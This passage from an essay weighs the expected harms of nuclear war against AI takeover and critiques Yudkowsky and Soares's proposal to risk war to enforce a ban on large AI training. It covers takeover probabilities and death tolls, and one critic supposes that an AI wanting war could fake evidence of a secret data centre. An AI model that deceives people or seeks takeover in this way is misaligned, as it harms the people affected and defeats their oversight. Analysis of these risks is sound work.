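They then price measures that include vaccine research, monitoring for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk for the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each of the 330 million Americans has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happens, so the measures would save about 180,000 American lives on average. American agencies base the dollar value of saving a life on what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range, and with a discount of 7 per cent a year, the benefit is $646 billion. About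 80 per cent of it goes to Americans already alive.

The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. But most of the money in the plan is for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow no more than about $10 billion each for nuclear weapons and AI. On the same assumptions, a $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000, which is much easier to believe than 0.1 percentage points.

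They also think governments should not base policy on premise 3, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that applied it literally might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. They argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much.

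### Counting deaths among people now alive

On these views, the comparison depends mainly on how many living people each catastrophe would kill. Suppose a great-power nuclear war would kill 2.5 billion people on average, close to Xia's famine estimate for 47 million tonnes of soot, and a takeover would kill 4 billion, following Greenblatt's guess of about half of humanity. War then causes more expected deaths if it is more than 1.6 times as likely as takeover. To cause more expected long-run loss, it would have to be about ten times as likely.

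Between those two ratios, the ranking depends on an ethical judgement about how to weigh deaths against long-run loss. With a 10 per cent chance of war and a 3 per cent chance of takeover, the expected deaths are 250 million from war and 120 million from takeover, but the expected long-run loss from takeover is three times that from war.

The published probabilities to 2100 give these results:

| Source of the probabilities | War | AI | Expected deaths from war | Expected deaths from AI |
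|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 2.1% | 100 million | 84 million |
| Nuclear and AI experts, 2022 | 8% | 12% | 200 million | 480 million |
| Rodriguez's average; AI experts in 2026, slow progress | 25% | 2% | 625 million | 80 million |
| Rodriguez's average; AI experts in 2026, rapid progress | 25% | 10% | 625 million | 400 million |
| Rodriguez's average; Christiano, 2023 | 25% | 22% | 625 million | 880 million |

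War is worse in three of the five rows, compared with only one when the measure was long-run loss. But this result depends heavily on the assumed death tolls. If a takeover killed 89 per cent of people, as Levin expects, war would be worse only in the third row. If the nuclear winter were mild and the war killed 500 million, war would have to be eight times as likely as takeover to cause more expected deaths. The estimates could also be wrong in the other direction. Shulman and Thornley cite Rodriguez's estimate that famine after an American-Russian war would kill 5.5 billion people on average, though Shulman expects fewer deaths, still in the billions.

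Many people will be unsure which measure is right. MacAskill and Assadi list several ways to put rival moral theories on a common scale and say that philosophers have not agreed on one. Under one of them, the gap between the best outcome and a worthless one is equally large for every theory. Someone who gives equal weight to the two measures would then score the war as

0.5 × 0.088 + 0.5 × 0.31 ≈ 0.20

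where 0.31 is the share of living people it kills, and the takeover as

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Multiplying these by the probabilities of 10 and 3 per cent gives 0.020 and 0.021, which is practically a tie. Another method starts from an ordinary harm, such as a stubbed toe, and assumes that it is equally bad under every theory. The long future is so large that it would then outweigh everything else, even for someone who thought premise 3 was probably false.

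### What Yudkowsky and Soares propose

The most dangerous use of the argument is to support a proposal to accept a higher risk of nuclear war to prevent AI takeover. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that this was far too little. He wanted to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI, limit how much computing power anyone could use, including governments and armies, and track every specialized chip sold.

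Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, other countries should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

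Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported Yudkowsky's position as a call to threaten countries with nuclear weapons, which he had not proposed. He explained afterwards that he meant the risk of a nuclear-armed country retaliating after a conventional attack, and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first should stay. The headline was more accurate, because he did rank preventing human extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear war.

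In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They want states to be ready to bomb unregistered data centres even if this risks nuclear war, because they argue that data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons can.

Yudkowsky restated the case in an April 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He imagines that North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a secret data centre. He argues that the United States and China should say plainly that they are terrified and will destroy it with conventional weapons if it stays open. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons. He wants the warning to be blunt because vague ones have led to war before, and he mentions the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because Britain's threats sounded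 too polite. He rejects violence by individuals because people rightly fear unpredictable force and because it wouldn't work.

### How critics replied

*The end is nigh*, a review in The Spectator, argued that the plan had "a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war", which would destroy humanity before AI could. It also expressed doubt that the great powers would trust one another to keep to the plan, or that China would do nothing while the United States attacked North Korea.

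One critic of the *Time* essay asked readers to suppose that China announces that AI endangers everyone and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI before Chinese aircraft attack Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at less than 1 per cent. Giving in would invite more ultimatums, so the United States would more likely speed up its research and hide its data centres. A world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would also have milder options, such as sanctions, cutting off chip supplies or spending trillions on safety research. An AI that wanted a war could also fake evidence of a secret data centre.

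The comparison with an ultimatum from one country isn't quite fair, since Yudkowsky wants a broad alliance that includes China and binds its own members first. The critic answers that the problem comes back as soon as a nuclear power refuses to join. Yudkowsky himself used Russia as the example of such a country in the clarification he wrote after the essay.

Other critics doubt that anyone could enforce the ban. Uranium enrichment needs large, specialized plants, but developers might spread AI training over ordinary servers or find methods that need less computing power. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty banning them. Defenders reply that imperfect treaties can still delay a danger, and they cite North Korea, which tested its first bomb 21 years after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

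### What the threat would have to achieve

Suppose that a policy raises the chance of a great-power nuclear war by w percentage points and lowers the chance of takeover by t. With the permanent-loss fractions from the example, it reduces the expected long-run loss only if

t × 0.9 > w × 0.088

so each extra point of war risk has to remove about a tenth of a point of takeover risk. If the threats raised the chance of war from 10 to 15 per cent, they would have to lower the chance of takeover by about half a point. For someone who thinks takeover is nearly certain without a ban, as Yudkowsky does, almost any effect would be enough. If the chance of takeover is 3 per cent, the threats must prevent about a sixth of it.

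Confidence in takeover is therefore the first thing the proposal needs, and the evidence for near certainty is thin. A review in Lawfare notes that the book's thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. None of these is settled. Another reviewer gave a 90 per cent chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, a 30 per cent chance that better methods then fail too, a 40 per cent chance that near misses don't lead people to shut the systems down, and an 80 per cent chance that the AI can take over. The product is

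0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The reviewer could easily be wrong about any of these, and breaking a risk into many steps tends to make it look small. But no one has a good enough argument for the 95 per cent figure to justify a policy that would be reckless at 2.6 per cent.

The case for the proposal also depends on confidence that humanity would recover from a war. If the permanent-loss fraction for war is 0.27, adding the same five percentage points of war risk is justified only if it removes at least 1.5 points of takeover risk, half of the 3 per cent total. If we count deaths among living people instead, it must remove at least 3.1 points. That is more than the whole takeover risk, so by this measure even a threat that worked perfectly would do more harm than good.

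Finally, the threat has to work everywhere. Yudkowsky himself stresses that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the victims, because the rest of the industry would carry on and reach the same result slightly later. A ban that held in most countries but not in one nuclear-armed state might therefore bring nearly all the extra danger of war and very little safety. Threats could even increase the risk of takeover by driving research into secret military laboratories. Suppose they have a 30 per cent chance of removing the 3 per cent takeover risk and a 10 per cent chance of doubling it. The takeover risk then falls by 0.6 points on average, just enough to justify the five points of war risk in the first calculation. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the takeover risk falls by 0.3 points, which isn't enough.

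A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* made a related complaint about every rule of this kind. Some people think we should reduce existential risk by slowing AI down, while others think careful developers must press ahead before careless ones do. Until somebody knows which group is right, people told to minimize the risk can't tell what to do.

None of this rules out an agreement to limit AI, sanctions and inspections to enforce it, or even the possibility that attacking a data centre could be worthwhile. But the case for running a serious risk of great-power war is much weaker, because it fails if any one of these assumptions is badly wrong.

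### Why a less permanent catastrophe is still unacceptable

Humanity might recover from a nuclear war, but the deaths would be permanent. Calling the war less permanent than an AI takeover compares it with something that might be even worse, and doesn't reduce the number of people the war would kill.

Premise 3 makes nuclear war worse in absolute terms. If the future could contain a trillion good lives, a permanent-loss fraction of 0.088 amounts to 88 billion lives, about eleven times the number of people alive today, in addition to those the war would kill. Anyone who cares enough about the long future to rank takeover first should therefore fear nuclear war more than most people do.

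Who would bear the risk also matters. If an alliance bombed a Russian data centre and Russia retaliated, people in India and Nigeria could starve because of a decision in which they had no say. An expected-loss calculation does not account for that objection, but most moral views limit what a government may do to bystanders, even for a very good cause.

In practice, governments rarely have to choose between the two dangers. Many of the measures Shulman and Thornley recommend reduce one without increasing the other, and an international commitment to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons could reduce both.
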